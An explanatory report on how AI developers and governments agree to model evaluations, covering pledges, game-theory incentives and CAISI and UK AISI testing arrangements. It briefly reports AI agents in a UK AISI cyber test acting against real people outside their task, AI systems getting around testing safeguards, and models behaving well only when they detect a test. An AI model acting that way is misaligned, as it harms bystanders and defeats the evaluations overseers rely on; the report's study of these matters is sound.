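# Getting every AI developer to accept model evaluations: agreements, signatories and stakeholder concerns

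## Why testing every developer's models takes an agreement

A model evaluation is a structured test of an AI model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, test their own models, and some also let government institutes or independent organisations test them. No single rule covers all of these companies. Since 2023, companies and governments have tried to make testing standard practice through measures such as public pledges, contracts and laws. All of these attempts face the same difficulty, which is that a company spends time and money on testing while much of the benefit goes to other people.

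### What a test looks like

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to measure how well AI models can carry out a cyberattack without human help. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the set-up. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network, but had no login for it. The model had to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research division and obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password as proof. The testers gave the models only this objective and planted no weakness for them to find. According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models reached the goal in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

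UK AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures capability and doesn't show what a member of the public could get out of the released product. A test of safeguards would use the released version with its filters on and measure how hard they are to get around. The other test conditions matter too, because nobody was defending the network in real time, some Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than the testers intended.

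Testers can run an evaluation during training, before release (pre-deployment testing) or after release. Many developers have a safety framework, a published policy that links evaluation results to safeguards or to a halt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these frameworks, nine of which specify when or how often evaluations should happen.

Evaluation results can depend heavily on when a model is tested. In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, an Anthropic model completed the easier of two simulated attacks, which has 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours, in 3 of 10 attempts. It never completed the harder one. UK AISI then tested a later checkpoint of the same model (a version saved later in training), which completed the easier attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the harder one in 3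 of 10. An agreement that requires only one test can miss an improvement that large. For some dangers, even a test just before release comes late, because the developer's staff may already be using the model.

### Own tests, outside evaluations and audits

A developer knows its model best and can test it at any time, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why developers' own tests tend to fall short. The company may fail to foresee the risks its system poses to others, and its safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early so that the product can ship. A government body or an independent evaluator (an organisation outside both the developer and government) has less of a stake in the launch date, provided it is independent of the developer, which may be paying it. The paper cites pre-deployment tests by UK AISI and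 its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which found problems that the developers fixed before release.

An audit is wider than a model evaluation and may include one. A qualified outsider checks whether a company's controls and claims are what the company says they are. Suppose a developer announces that its new model failed a test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks and is therefore safe to sell. An outside evaluator could run the test again. An auditor would also check whether the company tested the version it later sold, whether it left out less favorable runs, and who inside the company can use the model with its safeguards off. To do this, the auditor needs records and interviews as well as access to the model.

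Audits differ in how much the auditor accepts without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

### What access lets a tester find

Access is whatever a developer gives a tester to work with. The weakest useful kind is black-box access, in which the tester sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for any audit, because it yields evidence about the actual system and the same test keeps working when the developer changes the model's design. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that this minimum is not enough for a rigorous audit.

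Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe what testers gain from each increase in access. A black-box tester can find dangerous capabilities and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), and can find more if the developer supplies a version that wasn't trained to refuse or lets the tester read the model's written reasoning. Black-box testing is poor at finding rare behaviour. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

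Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. A tester can then estimate the one-in-10,000 chance directly, at least for a short answer, instead of waiting for that answer to appear. Charnock and colleagues also put basic fine-tuning (further training on the tester's own data) at this level. It can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed. White-box access covers the whole system, including the internal signals the model uses to compute and learn. Testers can alter those signals and sometimes uncover capabilities or misbehaviour that questioning had not revealed.

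Testing also depends on documents and time. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* uses the term "outside-the-box" access for contextual information about a system, which for Charnock and colleagues includes the training data, the safeguards and the developer's own test results. The EU code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of two Anthropic models in 2025 had a week or less. In a week, a tester can mostly run existing tests, with little chance to repair a failed run or design a new test.

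Developers have reasons to resist outside testing. A tester with grey-box access may be able to work out parts of a model's design, and notes on how to defeat its filters would help an attacker if they leaked. Supervising testers also takes staff time, and a longer evaluation can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting what each tester sees and using confidentiality agreements. That seems plausible for leaks, but these measures do much less to prevent delays, which a competitor can exploit.

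### Why a developer may skip a test it wants everyone to run

In a hypothetical example, two companies are each deciding whether to test their next model thoroughly before release. Payoffs measure each company's long-run interests in arbitrary units. If both test, each gets 12. If neither does, each gets 10, because accidents and public distrust hurt the whole industry. If only one tests, it releases late and gets 8, while its rival takes the customers and gets 13.

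Each company gets 12 if both test and 10 if both skip, so both would prefer that everyone tests. But if its rival tests, a company gets 13 by skipping and 12 by testing. If its rival skips, it gets 10 by skipping and 8 by testing. Each company does better by skipping whatever its rival does, so both skip and end up with 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose a company that skips evaluation faces a penalty, such as a fine, a lost contract or a higher insurance premium. The table shows one company's payoff in each case.

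| Charge for skipping | Rival tests: test | Rival tests: skip | Rival skips: test | Rival skips: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 11.5 | 8 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

At a charge of 4, each company does best by testing, whatever its rival does. At a charge of 1.5, a company does best by testing if its rival tests and by skipping if its rival skips, so there are two stable outcomes, one where both test and one where neither does. Which one occurs depends on what each company expects of the other. If a company thinks its rival will test with probability *p*, testing is worth 8 + 4*p* to it and skipping is worth 8.5 + 3*p*, so it tests only when *p* is above one half. Mutual assurance can therefore replace a heavier penalty, and a credible promise or a look at the rival's test results may be enough to provide it.

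The penalty deters developers only if they are likely enough to face it. If the penalty for skipping evaluations is 4 but an inspector catches only one in five developers who skip, the expected penalty is 0.8, and skipping is again the better choice whatever other developers do.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) make this argument about responsible development as a whole in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They list five things that make cooperation more likely: confidence that others will cooperate, a larger gain when everyone does, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for a company that doesn't cooperate when others do, and a worse outcome when nobody cooperates. They add that modeling the choice as a one-off game probably makes cooperation look less likely than it is. Companies release models repeatedly, and one that skips testing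 today can expect its rivals to skip it next time.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a much richer model with the same three regions. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face some risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. If that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is intermediate, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and if it is high, only restraint is. The model has no fines, and the shared danger deters racing in place of the charge. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm that cheats can then build up a lead before its rival reacts. This is a reason to test models before they are released.

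Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from stronger measures that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to take alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real and conclude that Anthropic should therefore push harder for regulation. They also worry that other companies will use the policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

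The protections Anthropic declines to promise on its own are mostly expensive ones, such as security against theft by states. It still commits to assessing its models and publishing reports on their risks. Running tests may well cost much less than acting on a bad result.

### What the example leaves out

With more than two companies, it is harder for each to trust that all the others will test. Suppose a company has five rivals, thinks each is 90% likely to test, and expects the benefit to be lost for everyone if any one of them skips. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that all five test is about 59%, just above the 50% the company needs to justify testing at a charge of 1.5. With seven rivals, the chance falls to 48%, so the company skips testing.

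Companies are also unequal, and one that is behind may weigh delay differently from the leader. In the restraint equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the follower races until it catches up, and only the leader ever holds back. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs, choosing each round between a safe step and a longer, unsafe one that added to their own risk of a setback. The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and neither did a player's general taste for risk. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe step when their rival had just done so, and those who were behind tended to choose it more often. These last two findings come from exploratory analysis of people playing a game,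 so they are weak evidence about corporations, but they are consistent with the theory.

The payoff of 12 assumes that tests find the problems they look for, but they can miss some. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models an evaluator who tests one copy of a model and, if satisfied, deploys another. A model that can tell the two situations apart may behave well in the first and badly in the second. Suppose tests were so unreliable that joint testing was worth only 9.5 to each company. A charge of 4 would still make both companies test, and both would be worse off than if neither had. An agreement could therefore end up strictly enforcing a poor test, which is a reason to let its tests change over time.

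Testing can itself cause harm. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people outside their task. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring, and resumed most of its work about two months later.

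Finally, the numbers include only the companies' gains and losses. They include harm to everyone else only to the extent that it affects the companies through customers, courts or regulators, so the public's interest in testing may be much larger than the gap between 10 and 12.

### Five questions for any agreement

The example suggests what to look for in an actual agreement.

1. **Who is bound?** A rival outside the agreement can still take the 13. Most agreements set a threshold, a level of capability, computing power or revenue at which duties begin.
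2. **What must be tested?** The duty may cover capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, and may or may not extend to models that a company uses only internally.
3. **Who tests, and with what access?** A promise of outside testing can mean a week with a public interface or a month with the model's internals.
4. **What follows a bad result?** If nothing does, the test only informs. If the consequences are severe, a company has a reason not to find the problem. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic's earlier policy had this flaw: crossing a capability threshold would have triggered costly protections or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.
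5. **Who checks compliance?** Without a check, the charge for skipping shrinks towards zero.

The people who have to live with the answers want different things from them.

| Party | Main worry | Raised by |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Trade secrets and security details may leak through testers | Charnock and colleagues |
| Small developers | Compliance may cost more than a small firm can reasonably bear | Anthropic |
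| Open-weight developers | Rules may assume a model that its maker keeps on its own servers | Brundage and colleagues |
| Governments | Officials may know too little about a system to regulate it sensibly | Askell and colleagues |
| Evaluators | Access and time may be too short for a confident verdict | Charnock and colleagues |
| Staff | Managers may press them to approve a release early | Brundage and colleagues |
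| Customers | They cannot check a seller's safety claims themselves | Brundage and colleagues |
| Insurers | The risks are too new and too poorly understood to price | Brundage and colleagues |

Open-weight developers publish their models' trained parameters for anyone to download, so they cannot recall a model if a later test goes badly. An agreement that left these developers out would not cover models that are fairly close to the frontier. In 2025, UK AISI found open-weight models six to ten months behind the frontier on cyber tests. A later comparison found narrower gaps, though the institute cautions that this does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the newest jumps in frontier capability.

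### Four forms of agreement

The loosest form of agreement is a pledge, a public promise backed by little except the company's reputation. In the two-company example, a pledge mainly affects *p*, each side's confidence in the other. A contract, such as one between a developer and a testing body, can set detailed, enforceable terms for access, timing and confidentiality, but it binds only those who sign.

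Under self-regulation, an industry pays for a body that sets and enforces rules for its members, and a public regulator often oversees that body. Companies that write rules together must also comply with antitrust law. Self-regulation has a mixed record in other industries. Askell and colleagues contrast the US nuclear industry's inspection body with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which has a weaker reputation. They suggest that the nuclear body may do better because a government regulator can monitor it and impose sanctions.

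A statute can require every company above its threshold to have its models tested, willing or not, and impose substantial penalties on those that don't comply. But it doesn't apply across the border, and Askell and colleagues warn that because AI companies can move fairly easily, countries may be tempted to compete for them with laxer rules.

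## Public pledges by companies, from Seoul to Paris

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The first was to test new models before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication, using outside experts as well as their own staff. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

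The pledge applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released. A company whose new model only matched its rivals' best did not have to test it, even if it was dangerous. Nobody was responsible for checking compliance, and the companies intended the pledge to last only until regulation covered the same ground.

### What companies promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further by asking companies to decide in advance which risks would make them stop. The British and South Korean governments, which hosted the summit, announced them as the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed at first. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral AI, along with G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the Middle East and Naver, Samsung and Zhipu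 from Asia. The other three were Inflection, Meta and xAI.

Each signatory promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should consider a model's capabilities, how well its safeguards work and, as appropriate, the results of tests by independent evaluators or governments. The commitments let each company choose its tests and set no minimum time or access for outside testers.

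Signatories also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless they reduced it, and to explain how they chose those thresholds. Suppose a company decides that its models must never enable a person without training to make a known nerve agent. It tests a new model, finds that it comes close, adds safeguards and judges how much risk remains. The company may go ahead if the risk is below the threshold, but it has promised not to develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguard can bring the risk that low. This is the strongest promise the companies made, and Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* puts it first in its account of the commitments.

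The weakness is that the company itself picks the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Governments may advise on thresholds but have no veto. A company that expects a halt to be expensive has an obvious reason to set its thresholds high or word them vaguely.

The commitments on outside scrutiny are weaker still. Signatories promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. In those cases they should still give the details to trusted parties such as their home governments. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess their models and their compliance, so a company could keep that promise by stating that no outsider does.

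The Seoul commitments also allow companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons. In 2026, Anthropic refused to promise some protections unilaterally. Critics can fairly call this a retreat, but it's hard to call it a breach of the commitments, because Anthropic explained its decision publicly.

There was already some reason to doubt the pledges when the companies signed them. A month earlier, Politico had reported that three of the four developers that agreed to pre-release testing at the 2023 Bletchley summit had not yet given the British institute pre-release access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

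### Who published a safety framework

Signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. This was the easiest of the Seoul promises to check. By the summit, the list of signatories had grown to 20, after 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined. The British government last updated its list on 7 February.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve frameworks, all from Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. None are from IBM, Mistral AI or the three Chinese signatories.

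The pledge did not prompt all twelve frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind released its own a few days before the Seoul summit. But Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs in February 2025, which suggests that the public deadline had some effect. It had less effect on the quality of the frameworks. xAI released a draft that applied only to future models and promised a revised version within three months, but the final version appeared in August, about three months late.

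This record gives some indication of how far developers can trust one another's pledges. Twelve of 20 signatories kept an easy and visible promise more or less on time. If each of five rivals had the same 60% chance of keeping a promise to test, and their decisions were independent, the chance of all five doing so would be about 8%. This estimate is too low for the largest American developers, all of which published a framework. But writing a policy is far easier than delaying a product, so a company's record on frameworks is only weak evidence of what it will do when a test goes badly.

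### How outsiders scored the promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 pledge. They turned its eight promises into a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had met it. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights (the trained parameters that an intruder could steal), with an average of 17% and 11 companies scoring zero.

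These scores measure disclosure, which is only part of compliance. A company may guard its weights well without saying how, so a zero on weight security doesn't show that it left them unprotected. The method is fairer on testing, since the companies had also promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits. The 16 companies include software firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, so the average is a poor guide to how frontier developers scored.

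Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the same twelve companies' frameworks under the Seoul commitments against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries (*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%.

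SaferAI's standard is much stricter than what the companies agreed to at Seoul, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that a company broke two-thirds of its promises. But some of the gaps do concern those promises directly. The researchers found that companies generally failed to specify the capability levels at which they would pause development. Without those levels, outsiders can't tell whether a company should have paused.

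Neither exercise shows whether a developer ran good tests, or whether it followed its own framework when a launch was close. Outsiders can grade a published policy, but to check whether the company followed it, they would need the records and interviews that an auditor gets. The Seoul commitments don't require companies to provide these.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

A dispute over one of Google's models shows how hard it is to establish that a company has broken a pledge. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. Google said that it had tested the model, that the release was "experimental", and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. It published a short model card (a summary of a model's abilities, limits and test results) on 16 April.

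In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, organised the letter. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that UK AISI and other outside testers rigorously checked its models for safety.

The Seoul commitments require signatories to assess a model before deploying it, and Google said it had done so. Signatories must also be open about how they carry out that duty, but the commitments set no date for publishing the results of a particular test. Read literally, they may allow a report three weeks after release. The parliamentarians still had a strong point about the commitments' purpose, because during those three weeks the public was using the model and nobody outside Google and its testers could judge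 whether the tests were adequate.

The label "experimental" makes the problem worse. If a company can use it to delay the report on a product that anyone can use, rivals can easily do the same. A rule could close this gap by tying publication to the first day the public can use a model, whatever the developer calls it.

### Chinese developers

Zhipu was the only company from mainland China among the original Seoul signatories. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. Several of the most important Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed the Seoul commitments, but they did sign domestic safety commitments published in December 2024 by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed industry body. The 17 signatories also included Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu.

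The Chinese signatories promised to set up safety teams and to test their models, including by red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. They also promised to protect data and infrastructure, disclose what their models can and can't do, and support research on frontier safety. These promises overlap a good deal with the Seoul text. The main difference is that the Chinese companies did not promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk or to halt a model that crossed them. A company could run every test it had promised, find a serious danger and still release the model without breaking its pledge.

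Public evidence of testing remained limited in the following months. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, graded seven developers in its *AI Safety Index* of summer 2025. Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported substantive tests for capabilities that could contribute to large-scale harm. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and Zhipu and DeepSeek each received an F. The institute cautioned that its index rewards self-governance and public disclosure, which are less common among Chinese companies, and that China already regulates AI by law. The F grades therefore mainly reflect a lack of public information about the two companies.

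In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. The laboratory then tested a range of Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and self-replication, and found that none crossed a red line. The tests show that Chinese researchers can run the kind of evaluation the Seoul commitments call for, but don't oblige DeepSeek or Alibaba to act on the results.

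### The September 2026 statement

By 2026, some governments wanted more than voluntary testing. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which appeared on the Finnish president's website. They wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. A day later, the number of countries had reached 21, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

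The leaders called on companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

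The statement is firmer on outside testing than the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised only to consider external results as appropriate. But no company signed it, and the leaders demanded mandatory testing from companies without saying who would make it mandatory. Each government would still have to pass a law or persuade developers to agree.

The supporters also included few countries with frontier developers. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but Stanciuc noted that the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were missing. The US and China matter most because their companies train most of the leading models. The UK's absence was more surprising, because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement.

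### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together on a single text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. About 50 people, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, joined the discussions by video (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the US did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta.

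The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries among its first signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI and Domyn. Four civil-society organisations also signed, including SaferAI and LawZero, the AI safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

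The declaration stayed open to new endorsements, and the lists of signatories soon diverged. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omits Sakana AI, without explanation. The wording also differs slightly. In the Canadian version, the signatories see an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification.

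The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and methods. They single out misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control over AI systems. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and results. This could be useful because developers currently report different tests in different ways, which makes the results hard for outsiders to compare. But the signatories set no dates for these commitments and don't say who decides which findings are sensitive.

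Their promise on outside testing has more qualifications. Developers will support tests by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The declaration doesn't name anyone to decide what is appropriate, so in practice each developer decides for itself. Companies can also keep their current practices, so one that has never admitted an outside tester can argue that its existing practice is to test alone. The promise also leaves open whether outside tests should come before release and what access the testers should have.

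Another passage is much stricter and omits the words "where appropriate". In it, all signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. However, the force of this promise depends on national law. It gives companies another reason to follow demanding standards that a government has set or recognised, but it has no effect where a government has none.

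At Paris, developers also promised to build mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. This covers models that the public never sees, which a duty to test before release could miss. Developers did not specify when they would use these mechanisms, although at Seoul companies had promised to define the conditions under which they would stop.

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers the declaration weak, and notes that it contains no shared risk limits. Without them, two developers could find the same dangerous capability, reach opposite decisions about release and both claim to have honoured the Paris Call. Developers also face no penalty for ignoring it. Macron announced that everyone had committed to better independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, but the qualified sentence on outside testing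 commits them to much less.

The argument for loose wording is that it gets more parties to sign. Rival companies and governments can start working on common methods while they still disagree about binding rules, and they can tighten the text later. The record of signatures only partly supports this argument.

| Developer | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Chinese pledge, 2024 | Paris, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
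| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zhipu | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Yes | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | Yes | No |

The Paris text was looser than the Seoul commitments but drew less support from companies. Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI had all accepted the Seoul commitments, including the promise to halt, yet none of them signed in Paris. The wording on outside testing probably did not keep them away, since it requires so little of them. Of the ten companies that originally signed in Paris, five had already signed in Seoul. The other five were Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia, none of which competes with OpenAI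 or Anthropic at the frontier of general-purpose models. Their support may help spread common methods, but it does little to reassure a frontier developer about its closest rivals.

The argument is somewhat stronger for governments. France, Japan and the UK were absent from the September statement when it came out, but all three accepted the Paris text. The UK's signature is especially useful for a common evaluation framework because UK AISI has more experience testing frontier models than most governments can draw on. But Germany, Spain, Australia and Singapore, which had backed mandatory testing in September, are not on the Paris list.

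## Testing agreements between developers and governments

In a testing agreement, one developer promises one government body access to its models. The two can settle matters such as timing, confidentiality and which version of the model the testers get. The Seoul and Paris pledges, in which every company made the same loose promises to everyone, leave these matters open. By May 2026, five American developers had testing agreements with CAISI. The agreements seem to have given government testers much better access than the pledges did, but a developer can still refuse, and outsiders know little about the terms.

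### From Bletchley to the first contracts

Government testing of unreleased models grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the second day, a group of governments that included the US and the UK, but not China, agreed with leading developers to work together on testing new models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. The summit's chair recorded this in a statement, not a contract. The statement specified no models, dates or form of access, so a company could delay testing for months without clearly breaking its word. That may help explain the delays in pre-release access that Politico reported the following April.

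Access improved over the summer of 2024. Before releasing Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, Anthropic let UK AISI test it, and UK AISI shared the results with its American counterpart under an agreement between the two governments. In August, according to MeriTalk, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) announced the first American agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after release. The parties also planned joint research on measuring and reducing risks.

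OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreement and said it was important for such testing to happen at the national level. The same week, California's legislature passed an AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed, so the company had a reason to show that a voluntary federal arrangement could work.

The British government has signed broader memoranda with individual companies. Its July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI covers infrastructure, public services and the exchange of technical information with UK AISI. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding.

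### The May 2026 agreements

On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a release from its parent agency, NIST, also reports that CAISI renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. CAISI didn't say which clauses had changed. Judging by its description of the agreements' purpose, the new priorities seem to be national security, which the tests concentrate on, and helping the government understand "the state of international AI competition".

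The announcement covers the three American developers that compete most closely at the frontier, but doesn't mention Meta, Amazon or any Chinese developer. CAISI can test open-weight models without a contract by downloading them, but only after they are released. It published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models in September 2025.

### How a test proceeds

A test starts when a developer tells the government that a new model is coming. CAISI has not announced how much notice the agreements require, or how the parties decide which models to test. Without a minimum notice period, testers could get a week or less, as some outside evaluators did in 2025.

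The developer then provides the model, often in more than one version. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. These versions let testers measure what an attacker could do after getting around the safeguards or stealing the model.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one such set-up. In 43 test runs, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, and the testers had deliberately turned on internet access, as was their standard practice at the time. In nine runs the model acted against real people and organisations, which led UK AISI to pause its riskiest cyber tests.

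Evaluators testing safeguards can work out which layer of protection failed if they can compare differently protected versions of the model. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had given CAISI and UK AISI versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with prototypes of its filters. OpenAI described similar access that month, including internal documents and models it had not trained to refuse.

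Some tests take place in classified settings, as CAISI's agreements allow. Government specialists can then ask about weapons or secret vulnerabilities without revealing to the company what they know. But the developer may learn that its model gave a dangerous answer without learning the question, which makes the problem harder to fix. Staff from other agencies can join the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

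After testing a model, the testers report their findings to the developer. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent could have taken control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic restructured part of its safeguards after government testers found a way around them. These results are useful, but the accounts of them come from companies with an interest in showing that the arrangement works. The accounts don't include how often a company received a warning and did nothing.

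The developer decides whether to release the model. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can stop a release, and CAISI describes the changes developers make after its tests as voluntary. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI says it wants to contribute to shared technical standards and isn't trying to impose requirements on developers.

CAISI announced its agreements without publishing the contracts, so several terms that would matter in a dispute are unknown.

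| Question | What CAISI has announced |
|---|---|
| When does access begin? | Before public release, with no stated minimum |
| What do the tests cover? | Mainly capabilities and risks that bear on national security |
| Which version do testers get? | Frequently one with reduced safeguards or none |
| Who may take part? | Evaluators from across government |
| How long may the government keep the model or the test data? | Nothing |
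| Who decides whether to publish results? | Nothing |
| How can either side end the agreement? | Nothing |

Of the missing terms, those on ending an agreement may matter most. If a developer can withdraw at short notice without penalty, it has little more to lose by skipping a test than it would under a pledge.

### One published test and many unpublished ones

The American and British institutes published their first joint pre-release evaluation, of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024. They ran separate but complementary tests of the model's biological knowledge, cyber skills, software and AI development skills, and safeguards. For comparison, they gave many of the same tasks to the previous version and to two OpenAI models.

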